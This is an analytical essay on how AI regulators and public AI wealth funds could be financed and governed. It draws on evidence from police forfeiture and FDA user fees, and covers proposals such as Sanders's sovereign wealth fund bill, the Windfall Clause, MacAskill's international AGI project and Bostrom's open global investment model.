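American police can often keep cash, cars and other property that they connect with a crime, sometimes even when the owner has not been convicted or charged. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2007) studies how police and county governments respond to this, using records from officials in Arizona, California, Florida, Michigan, New York and Pennsylvania.

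Counties cut police budgets to take back a significant part of the seized money that police were allowed to keep, and the police responded to what they gained after the cuts. Suppose two forces each seize $1 million and state law lets both keep 80%. One county leaves its police budget unchanged, so its force gains $800,000. The other cuts the budget by $600,000, so its force gains only $200,000. Baicker and Jacobson's results suggest that the first force would seize more, even though the law lets both keep the same share.

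This is the Mercatus Center's objection in practice. If legislators gave an AI body its own income to make it independent, a later government might cut its ordinary funding by the same amount. The body would then need the fees just to maintain its original budget.

Revenue can also change whom the police arrest. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) used a national sample to compare places with budget deficits across states with different rules on how much seized property police can keep. Where police could keep more, deficits led to more arrests of black and Hispanic people for drugs and drunk driving. Arrests of white people for these offences did not change, but arrests of white people for prostitution rose. The paper also found that fine and forfeiture revenue rises faster with drug arrests than with arrests for violent crime, so a force that needs money has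 a reason to prefer drug cases.

Relying on fees and fines may also harm other police work. Goldstein, Sances and You (2020), in *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, found that police in cities that rely more on fees and fines solve fewer violent and property crimes. Cities with poor police departments may also be the ones that need fines, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the studies that track changes in budgets or laws. The finding is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that rewarding one task can lead people to neglect others. An AI inspectorate funded by fines might likewise pursue missed paperwork deadlines before looking for hidden dangers.

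The best evidence for letting police keep the proceeds of forfeited property comes from a 1984 federal law, which allowed local forces that worked with federal agents to receive up to 80% of those proceeds. The law made a bigger difference in states whose own rules were stricter. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) found that crime fell about 17% in places where police could now keep more than state law had allowed. Enforcers who profit from their work may do more of it, and some of that work is useful.

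The Institute for Justice's *Does Forfeiture Work?* (2021) used later data from Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota to test whether more forfeiture helps police fight crime, and found no sign that it does. The institute campaigns and litigates against forfeiture, so it isn't neutral, but Kantor and colleagues rely on a single change in the law during a decade when much else about drug crime was changing. It remains unclear whether the incentive lowers crime, but there is much better evidence that it changes what police do.

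### Drug companies' fees

Drug regulation is closer to AI oversight than traffic policing is, because the regulator has to judge complicated products that companies are impatient to sell. Before 1992 the FDA was slow, partly because Congress would not pay for more reviewers. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines. The average approval time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs.

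Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales and the dates of approvals and withdrawals to estimate the value of faster reviews under the fee laws. They estimated that producers gained $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, and that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs approved under the fee laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They call this figure an "extreme upper bound" because it attributes every withdrawal to the fee laws and assumes that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone.

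That bound depends on how many people the withdrawn drugs killed, and the estimate of those deaths looks far too low. Philipson and colleagues counted deaths that doctors, companies and patients had reported to the FDA, and most harm from drugs goes unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, the reports included 1,349 deaths. But in 2005 David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues compared Vioxx patients with people who took similar drugs, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those cases were fatal, the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, that is about 627,000 years, twice the highest estimate of the benefit.

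Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. The agency might also have approved Vioxx without the fees, in which case the fee laws are not to blame. The episode still shows how much one mistake can matter when a regulator's decisions affect millions of people. An AI regulator could approve twenty models that prove safe, then approve one whose harm outweighs the benefits of all twenty.

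#### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn looked for harm from the deadlines themselves by comparing the timing of drug approvals with later safety problems, including withdrawals and new label warnings (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). The FDA approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the two months before the deadline. Severe safety problems later appeared in 14% of those 97, compared with 3% of the other 216.

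These percentages represent about 14 drugs in the first group and six or seven in the second, so a few errors could change them a lot. The FDA found some errors, and Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had left out four or five serious warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the rate for the other drugs rose to 5% after the corrections, but that he maintained that approvals close to the deadline were riskier. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drugs, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

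*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger study, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs involved had more safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputes the analysis. The pile-up is easier to establish than any harm from the deadlines, because difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. Reviewers would then decide on the riskiest drugs near the deadline even if they never hurried.

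None of this work isolates the effect of who pays. A company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency doesn't lose the fee by refusing. The pressure comes from the terms attached to the fees, since Congress has to renew them every few years and looks at whether the agency met its deadlines. If Congress had paid for the extra reviewers with taxes and set the same deadlines, Carpenter's result might have been the same. An AI body could take industry money without promising decisions by a certain date.

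### Keeping the money away from the decision

The simplest legal device is to send fines to the treasury. US federal law already requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it there, unless Congress makes an exception. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority keeps enough from its fines to cover the cost of enforcement and hands over the rest. This limits its profit, but it still has to win some cases to recover those costs. *A Proposal to End Regressive Taxation through Law Enforcement* (Makowsky 2019) recommends that American states collect the fines and share them among towns regardless of which town issued them. Towns as a group would lose no revenue, but each would gain almost nothing from writing an extra ticket.

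Legislators can also cap fees at what the regulator's work costs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress sets the budget before the commission divides the bill among them. This order is important because a body that sets its own budget can obey the cap and still grow every year, since hiring more people raises its costs and so raises the cap.

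Congress set a different safeguard for the drug fees by letting the FDA collect them only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum. This guards against what Baicker and Jacobson found in the counties, which reduced their other funding for police when police seized more assets.

The third device is yearly appropriation, under which the body can spend only what the legislature votes each year, whoever supplies the money. It offers the most democratic control, because legislators can cut off funding within months if officials abuse their powers or take on work nobody gave them.

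#### How a legislature can starve a regulator

A legislature that controls a regulator's budget can also weaken the regulator without openly repealing the law it enforces. A developer that wants less inspection therefore only has to persuade politicians that the inspectorate should spend less. The Minerals Management Service struggled to supervise deepwater drilling on a flat budget. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the US tax authority's funding fell by about 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018, while the share of individual tax returns it examined fell by nearly half.

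Congress tried to avoid this problem when it moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Federal Reserve still funds the bureau, without a yearly vote in Congress. The bureau's director may draw whatever is reasonably necessary, up to a cap that Congress originally set at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Penalties go into a separate fund, mainly to compensate victims, so the bureau can't raise its budget by fining more people.

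A trade association of lenders argued that the arrangement broke the constitutional rule that only Congress may appropriate public money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source for specified purposes, and that the Constitution does not require Congress to vote the money every year. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that this would let Congress give up its main control over an agency. The ruling would probably allow Congress to give an AI regulator standing funding, provided the law named the source and the purpose.

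But standing funds protected the bureau less than its designers had hoped. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who wanted a much smaller bureau, declined to draw its next instalment of funding. Congress cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% that July. An agency with its own source of money can keep operating when an appropriations committee opposes it, but it still depends on whoever appoints its director and on a legislature that can change the law.

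### A hypothetical body with two payers

Suppose an AI body is funded by a levy of 0.1% on the revenue of two developers, which earn $70 billion and $65 billion a year. It receives $70 million from the first and $65 million from the second, or $135 million in all.

Its inspectors then find a serious flaw in the larger developer's models and want to stop its sales for 90 days. The developer would lose about $17.3 billion in revenue, and the body would lose 0.1% of that, or about $17 million, which is 13% of its budget. It would lose this money just as it had to investigate the flaw and perhaps defend the order in court, so stopping the sales might force the director to dismiss inspectors. If the developer closed for good, the body would lose more than half of its income.

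If the body could keep the fines it imposed, fining the larger developer 1% of its revenue would bring in $700 million, enough to run the body for five years. The director would then have a strong financial reason to fine the company and leave the dangerous model on sale.

Under a fixed charge, the legislature would instead decide that the work costs $135 million and bill the developers for that amount, whatever they sold during the year.

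| Funding rule | Ordinary year | Larger developer's sales stopped for 90 days | Larger developer fined $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% levy, body keeps fines | $135 million | $118 million | $835 million |
| 0.1% levy, fines go to the treasury | $135 million | $118 million | $135 million |
| Fixed charge at cost, fines go to the treasury | $135 million | $135 million | $135 million |

The fixed charge also stops the body from growing merely because the industry does. If AI revenues tripled, the levy would bring in $405 million even if the number of models to inspect stayed the same. Under the fixed charge, the legislature would have to decide whether a larger industry needed more inspectors, and it might well decide that it did.

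Dividing the bill is harder. These two companies could easily pay equal shares of $67.5 million each, but a bill that size would ruin a small newcomer. Shares based on the previous year's revenue would be fairer. After the 90-day stop, the larger developer's share would fall to about $60 million and its rival's would rise to about $75 million, but the total would not change. The rival might complain about paying for someone else's misconduct, so the law could require shares to be calculated as if no revenue had been lost through a safety order.

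No formula solves the problem of losing a payer. If one of the two payers left the country or went bankrupt, the other would face the whole bill, about 0.2% of its revenue. It could afford that, but it would have a strong argument for a smaller inspectorate. A reserve worth a year's spending would give the legislature time to find another source of money, and a cap on the reserve would prevent the body from saving for unapproved projects.

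### From police and drugs to a handful of developers

The police studies show that police who keep fines look for more offences, particularly profitable ones, while the drug studies raise the worry that the FDA may approve drugs too readily. Whether income makes a regulator harsh or lenient therefore depends largely on what triggers the payment. Keeping fines would give a body a reason to punish too much, whereas taking a share of sales would give it a reason to allow products it should forbid.

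The police studies have large samples and clear changes in incentives, so they are good evidence that public officials respond to money even when they don't personally receive any of it. But their effect sizes don't apply to an AI body. A police officer decides many times a day whether to write a ticket, and most drivers pay. An AI body might make a few major decisions a year, with journalists and legislators watching and a wealthy company ready to sue. Publicity could make it harder for the director to put the body's budget first, but each decision would involve far more money than a speeding fine.

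The evidence on drug regulation is closer to this subject, but its methods are weaker. It also comes from an agency that many companies fund. If the FDA offends one company, the others keep paying, and Congress still supplies part of the money. In the hypothetical case, each of the two developers would provide about half of the regulator's budget, and its staff would know it. There is no good statistical study of a safety regulator in that position, and there may never be one, because such a regulator would make so few decisions.

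That is a reason to prefer rules that don't depend on measuring the effect. A fixed charge and a ban on keeping fines would do the public little harm even if AI officials would have resisted the temptation anyway. Freeing the body from yearly votes has a greater drawback, because it protects the body from legislators with legitimate complaints as well as from lobbyists. A budget fixed for several years, with a minimum that only a new law could reduce, is a compromise. It would give a developer fewer chances to have the inspectorate's money cut, although with only two large payers, each would still have a great deal to gain from trying whenever the budget came up for a vote.

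## Proposals for taxing, holding and spending large revenues from frontier AI

The hypothetical AI inspectorate funded by two developers would have a budget of $135 million, a tiny part of what frontier AI may earn. Other proposals target those earnings. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to put shares that he values at $7 trillion into a public fund. His bill would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund a year, or $350 billion, about 2,600 times the inspectorate's budget.

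A government can raise revenue from frontier AI by taxing profits or sales, by charging royalties for something the public owns, as oil states do, or by taking shares in the companies. Shares usually also come with votes. In each case, the government has to decide who holds the money and who may spend it.

### Sanders's plan to take half of each large AI company

Sanders published the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in June. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

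Companies would pay by issuing enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, which would halve its existing owners' percentage stake.

Senator Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill also applies it to shares issued later. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and has 200 million shares at $1,000 each, half of them in the fund. To raise $10 billion, the company sells 10 million new shares to investors and must give the fund another 10 million for free. There are now 220 million shares, so the price stays at $1,000 only if the company is worth $220 billion. The $10 billion raised therefore has to increase the company's value by $20 billion for the existing private owners to break even.

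That is a heavy burden on companies that depend on outside capital. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill would treat many foreign companies that take over American ones as American for tax purposes, but this would do little to stop investors from backing new companies abroad instead.

#### Who would vote the shares

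A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, located in the Treasury, would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own any part of the companies they oversee, and for five years after leaving they could not work for one.

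The commission would cast all the fund's votes and elect as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. With exactly half the votes, it could block any ordinary resolution, and it would win most contested votes because some private shareholders never vote.

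This would give the government a say over safety from inside each company. However, the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. If the commission told every developer to delay the same kind of dangerous model, a company could argue in court that the ban applied. Sanders has said that the public must be able to slow AI down, so he would probably want an exception for safety.

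#### What the fund could pay for

Congress could appropriate 5% of the fund's average value during the year, less running costs. It could spend this on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing. The fund could not rescue failing companies. If Congress paid out the whole $350 billion in cash, each American would get a little over $1,000.

The bill does not explain where the cash would come from. Under the bill, Congress's withdrawals cannot force a sale of shares, and many fast-growing companies pay no dividends. To supply $350 billion through dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, since private owners would receive the other half. The commission could sell shares voluntarily, but it would then lose votes. Otherwise it would have to press the companies for cash, which would be hard to reconcile with its duty to protect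 public safety.

The fund would cover the commission's own costs, without a cap or a yearly vote. Even 0.01% of $7 trillion is $700 million.

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Democratic control of Congress from January improves its chances of a hearing, but the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

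### The Windfall Clause

In the best-known earlier proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), AI companies would voluntarily promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

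| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total it owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. At today's level of world output, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded $100 billion.

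O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise costs a company little at the time it signs. If the company has a 1% chance of such profits, and future money is discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They also cite this low expected cost to argue that directors may lawfully sign. That argument weakens as enormous profits become more likely, so a leading developer would find the clause harder to justify to its shareholders now than in 2019.

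The clause's proponents accept that taxation might be better overall. But a clause needs the consent of one company at a time, not a political majority, and it can send money abroad, which national taxes rarely do. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle course for sharing AI profits where taxes might be insufficient.

The proposal's weak point is how the money would be spent. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors who are effective, accountable, legitimate and suitable to the developers, but they leave open who these would be. They also worry that companies could use loopholes to avoid paying, or simply break their promise.

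### Warner's fund and the developers' proposals

Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, from July, is much more limited. Under a rule called bonus depreciation, American companies can deduct the full cost of much of their equipment from taxable income in the year they start using it. The bill would end this for AI data centres and make their owners spread the deduction over several years. The Treasury would transfer the extra revenue to the fund each year.

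Much of this revenue is tax that would otherwise be collected later. Suppose companies buy $100 billion of equipment and pay tax at 21%. Deducting the full amount immediately saves them $21 billion in the first year. If they instead deduct a fifth each year for five years, they save $4.2 billion a year, so the government collects $16.8 billion more in the first year and $4.2 billion less in each of the next four. The fund would have a steady income only if investment kept growing.

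The bill divides up control of the money. The Treasury secretary would be its trustee and could invest it only in US government bonds. The labor secretary could spend it only after Congress appropriated it, and only on helping workers and employers adapt and on improving data about jobs. A board of business, labor and public representatives would advise. The arrangement would end after five years. The bill would also require the money to add to existing spending instead of replacing it, although that is hard to enforce when nobody knows what Congress would have spent otherwise.

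Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed public wealth funds and taxes on tokens, the chunks of text that models produce, among policies worth studying. It included work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who think a token tax might suit an economy in which people are still the main consumers, but that taxes on compute might work better if AI systems came to use much of the economy's resources. Anthropic said the ideas weren't necessarily its own positions, but Sanders's bill cites the wealth fund as something Anthropic "has proposed".

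In June 2026 the company went further on one point, recommending investment accounts for all Americans that could hold shares in AI companies (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted the government to start before job losses became visible so that the savings had time to grow. It named wealth funds and levies on AI use as options if unemployment passed its historical peaks, but was not ready to advocate them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also said that month that a basic income funded by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains might become necessary.

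OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as early and exploratory, proposes a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold shares in AI companies and in the wider economy. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50%. In July the Financial Times reported that he had suggested putting a 5% stake in each leading American developer into a fund modelled on Alaska's. A 5% stake in OpenAI was then worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

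*El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, a Spanish-language article by Hill and Menke, estimates that 5% of six large companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have nothing left. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund instead. They describe Altman's plan as one that would run out, but it is reportedly modeled on Alaska's fund, which is permanent.

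### Spending rules in Norway, Alaska and the seabed treaty

Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2.2 trillion. By law, money can leave the fund only for the national budget, after a vote in parliament. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The guideline is not a law, and governments may spend more in a recession, as they did in 2020.

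The finance ministry sets the fund's investment rules, and the central bank manages the fund. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so it doesn't control the companies it invests in.

Alaska protects the principal more firmly. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties and certain other mineral income, and to use the principal only for investments. The legislature decides how to use the earnings, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from them. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. The fund did not collapse between those years, but legislators choose each year between dividends and public services, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs an appropriation like other spending.

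Sanders's 5% resembles Alaska's current limit on yearly withdrawals, but Alaska applies its percentage to the fund's average value over five earlier years, while Sanders would use the current year's value. Suppose each fund holds $1 trillion and loses half its value at the start of a year. Sanders's payout would drop immediately from $50 billion to $25 billion, perhaps just as an AI slump was putting people out of work. Alaska's would stay at $50 billion for that year and the next, which would protect recipients but take 10% a year from the halved fund. A fund that owns only AI companies is more likely to suffer such a fall than a diversified one.

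The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) covers mining of the deep seabed, which belongs to no country. Its International Seabed Authority licenses this mining and may charge miners for it. Under Article 173, the authority must first pay its administrative costs. It may then share what remains among countries, fund the Enterprise (its planned mining arm), or help developing countries whose economies suffer from the new supply of minerals. Article 140 requires it to share benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

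A 1994 agreement made these powers more acceptable to rich countries. The authority must now base financial decisions on the recommendations of a 15-member finance committee, and the five largest contributors to the budget have seats on it until the authority can support itself. These rules are the closest model for an international AI body with royalties or profits to distribute, such as the joint project in Forethought's draft treaty. But the authority had approved no commercial mining by 2025, so nobody has seen how its members would divide a large sum. It is also a poor model for separating functions, since the same organisation makes the environmental rules, collects the royalties and may one day mine.

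### Governments that depend less on taxpayers

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used Iran to describe a "rentier state", which lives largely on payments from foreigners for its resources. Later writers argued that such a government can avoid taxing its people and so needs their consent less. The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He also found some support for both the tax explanation and the explanation that oil money pays for repression.

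Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries like these can't isolate its effect on democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the 19th century, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data in 2014 and argued that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took most of the oil profits from foreign companies. If they are right, public ownership is part of what makes resource income politically dangerous, which is a problem for proposals that the state own half of the AI industry.

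The evidence of causation is better at a local level. Brazil's federal government gives towns more money when their populations pass fixed thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, compared towns just above and just below these thresholds and found that larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. The money came from a national government, but the mayors were in a similar position to officials who receive an AI windfall.

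Norway had competitive elections and a working tax system before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy. The United States would start from a similar position. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so Congress would still depend on taxpayers if it received another $350 billion. The danger to democracy grows if AI replaces much human work, because income taxes would shrink while AI profits grew. If a few companies supplied most of the government's money, leverage over the government would shift from workers to those companies.

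The risk is more immediate for a specialised body. An AI agency with a budget of $135 million would depend on the legislature, but would no longer do so if it had a claim on $350 billion. Dependence on a windfall should therefore be measured relative to the size of the body that receives it, and most AI bodies would be very small compared with the windfall.

### Keeping the regulator away from the profits

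A regulator that gained from AI profits would have the same reason to be lenient as one funded by a levy on sales, but with much more money at stake. If a public fund owned half of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety order that cut the developer's value by 10% would cost the fund $50 billion. A regulator that held the fund would have to explain that loss to everyone who was counting on the money, while nobody would see the accident it had prevented.

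The companies' own offers raise similar doubts. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's proposal became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. The timing alone doesn't establish OpenAI's motives, but Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

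Putting the fund and the regulator in different agencies keeps the conflict out of the inspectors' budget, but the government still has it, because a president who wants the fund to grow can appoint a lenient regulator. Smaller holdings reduce the temptation. With a 5% stake, the same safety order would cost the fund $5 billion. Holding shares without control also helps, as the US government did when it bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without taking a seat on the board. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake* reports that Canada's AI minister, by contrast, defended a public investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the developer Cohere partly because it provides "a seat at the table".

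The oil industry provides some evidence on whether separate agencies help. Norway has long kept oil policy, regulation and commercial operations apart, and in 2004 it also separated safety regulation from the agency that manages its oil resources. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011) and found that separation worked best in countries with capable institutions and real political competition. Some countries without these did better when they kept the functions together, because they had too few skilled officials to staff several agencies. The United States and most of Europe could easily staff a separate fund, but a poor country might not be able to.

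In a serious argument on the other side, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people who receive part of the gains will be less likely to support a drastic political reaction. Someone who has lost a job to AI and receives nothing may vote to ban the technology or to elect someone who promises to seize it. Shared gains could also help bring countries without frontier developers into a safety treaty.

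Public shareholders might even accept more regulation than private ones. In the example, the safety order would reduce a 5% annual payout by $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each American, and many people would pay that to avoid a serious accident. Private owners with most of their wealth in the company would be less willing to accept the loss. A fund that also invested across the rest of the economy would have another reason to prevent accidents, because a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and banks would damage its other investments.

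But a fund outside the regulator could pay the same dividend and win the same support. It is also uncertain how much a dividend would increase support for regulating AI. Alaskans have strongly defended their dividend, and Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising larger cheques, but people can support a payment without supporting regulation of the industry that funds it. Voters who received AI dividends might oppose any order that reduced them.

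### Spending by the body, the budget or the public

A body that spends the money itself can act quickly and use its expertise. This may suit a small, defined task such as safety grants. But with hundreds of billions of dollars, its officials would be choosing between schools, hospitals and income support, which is work for elected legislators. Charities, local governments and researchers that relied on its funding would also hesitate to criticise its safety decisions.

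Paying the money into the general budget, as Norway does, lets legislators weigh all its possible uses against each other, but it also makes the money hard to track. Congress could cut other taxes or borrow less, and voters might never find out what they had gained from AI. A spending limit like Norway's preserves the fund, but it is a guideline and works only if politicians are willing to follow it.

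Direct payments are easy to see, leave officials little discretion, and give people a reason to notice if somebody raids the fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in a 2022 study that Alaska's dividend had increased part-time work but had not reduced overall employment. This eases the common worry that people will stop working, but Alaska's payments are small, so the result may not hold for a full basic income. Direct payments also don't supply public goods such as better safety tests.

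A national fund would probably work best if the tax authority collected the money, an independent manager invested it widely, and the legislature divided a capped yearly payout between cheques and services. The regulator would get its ordinary budget and no share of the returns. An international body has no legislature to divide the payout, so its members would need to agree on a formula before the money arrived, while none of them knew how much they could lose under it.

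## Limits on a body that builds or holds frontier AI itself

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a treaty that sets out in advance how an international AI project would share its profits. The project would earn them by building artificial general intelligence, so its members would also have to decide who could run, copy or switch off the most capable AI system in the world. An inspectorate has much less to misuse, so anyone who wants a public body to build AI has to show that the benefits justify the extra danger.

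### The case for a joint project, and its author's doubts

MacAskill describes the project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of skill. He compares a project run by several democracies with three alternatives: a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies, and a global project under the United Nations.

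MacAskill's main argument is that a project with a monopoly could slow down when its AI became dangerous, whereas a company racing against others may lose its lead if it stops to fix a safety problem. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The US government could also run a monopoly, but a president who controlled it might use it to become a dictator. Several governments running one together would be more likely to insist on checks. A UN project would be more legitimate, but he considers it less feasible.

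To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so he would start fairly soon, before outspending the industry becomes too expensive for governments. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop. But governments that had spent trillions of dollars might find it very hard to stop.

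MacAskill's support is tentative. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions, the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI systems doing AI research will speed up progress only moderately, and that companies will make their systems safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would make a monopoly less valuable.

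*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, also from Forethought, leans towards the opposite view. Its best guess is that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

### Companies with shareholders around the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving the building of AGI to companies and letting people, pension funds and governments worldwide buy shares in the leading developers. The host country, probably the United States, would still regulate these companies and could block a dangerous product or stop further development. But it would promise not to nationalise them, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

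Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments could invent for AGI. A rival country with a large stake in the project would have less reason to sabotage it, and wealthy investors at home would resist an attempt to seize it. Governments wouldn't have to fund the project or wait for a treaty.

He also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than a national project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of a national project and no one else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is a small improvement, and acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

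Control could also be much more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote, 99 with 10 votes and one with 1,000. The owner of that last share would receive 0.1% of the profits but hold 34.6% of the 2,890 votes, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, so the rules for issuing the shares with more votes would matter as much as who could buy the ordinary ones.

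Two of his safeguards may conflict, because investors want protection against seizure and the public needs a government that can shut a company down. A 90-day safety order would cost shareholders a lot of money, and they might call it a disguised seizure. Any treaty that protected investors would therefore need an exception for safety orders, and a hostile government could abuse that exception. Investors with political influence might also resist safety orders as strongly as they resisted nationalisation.

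Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there are several, the model resembles the present industry and keeps the problem MacAskill wants to solve, since a company that holds back a dangerous product may lose business to a competitor. If there is only one, the government would have to suppress or merge the others. Bostrom also expects that rivals such as China might keep their own projects even if they held shares in the American one.

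### Whether governments can build AI well

The free-market objection is that the state would build AI badly. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, responds to the commentator Ezra Klein's suggestion that the government develop a "public option" to compete with private models. He argues that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, that officials would have to bid against the richest companies in history for chips and engineers, and that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres. He adds that presidents could influence which news sources and values the model favoured.

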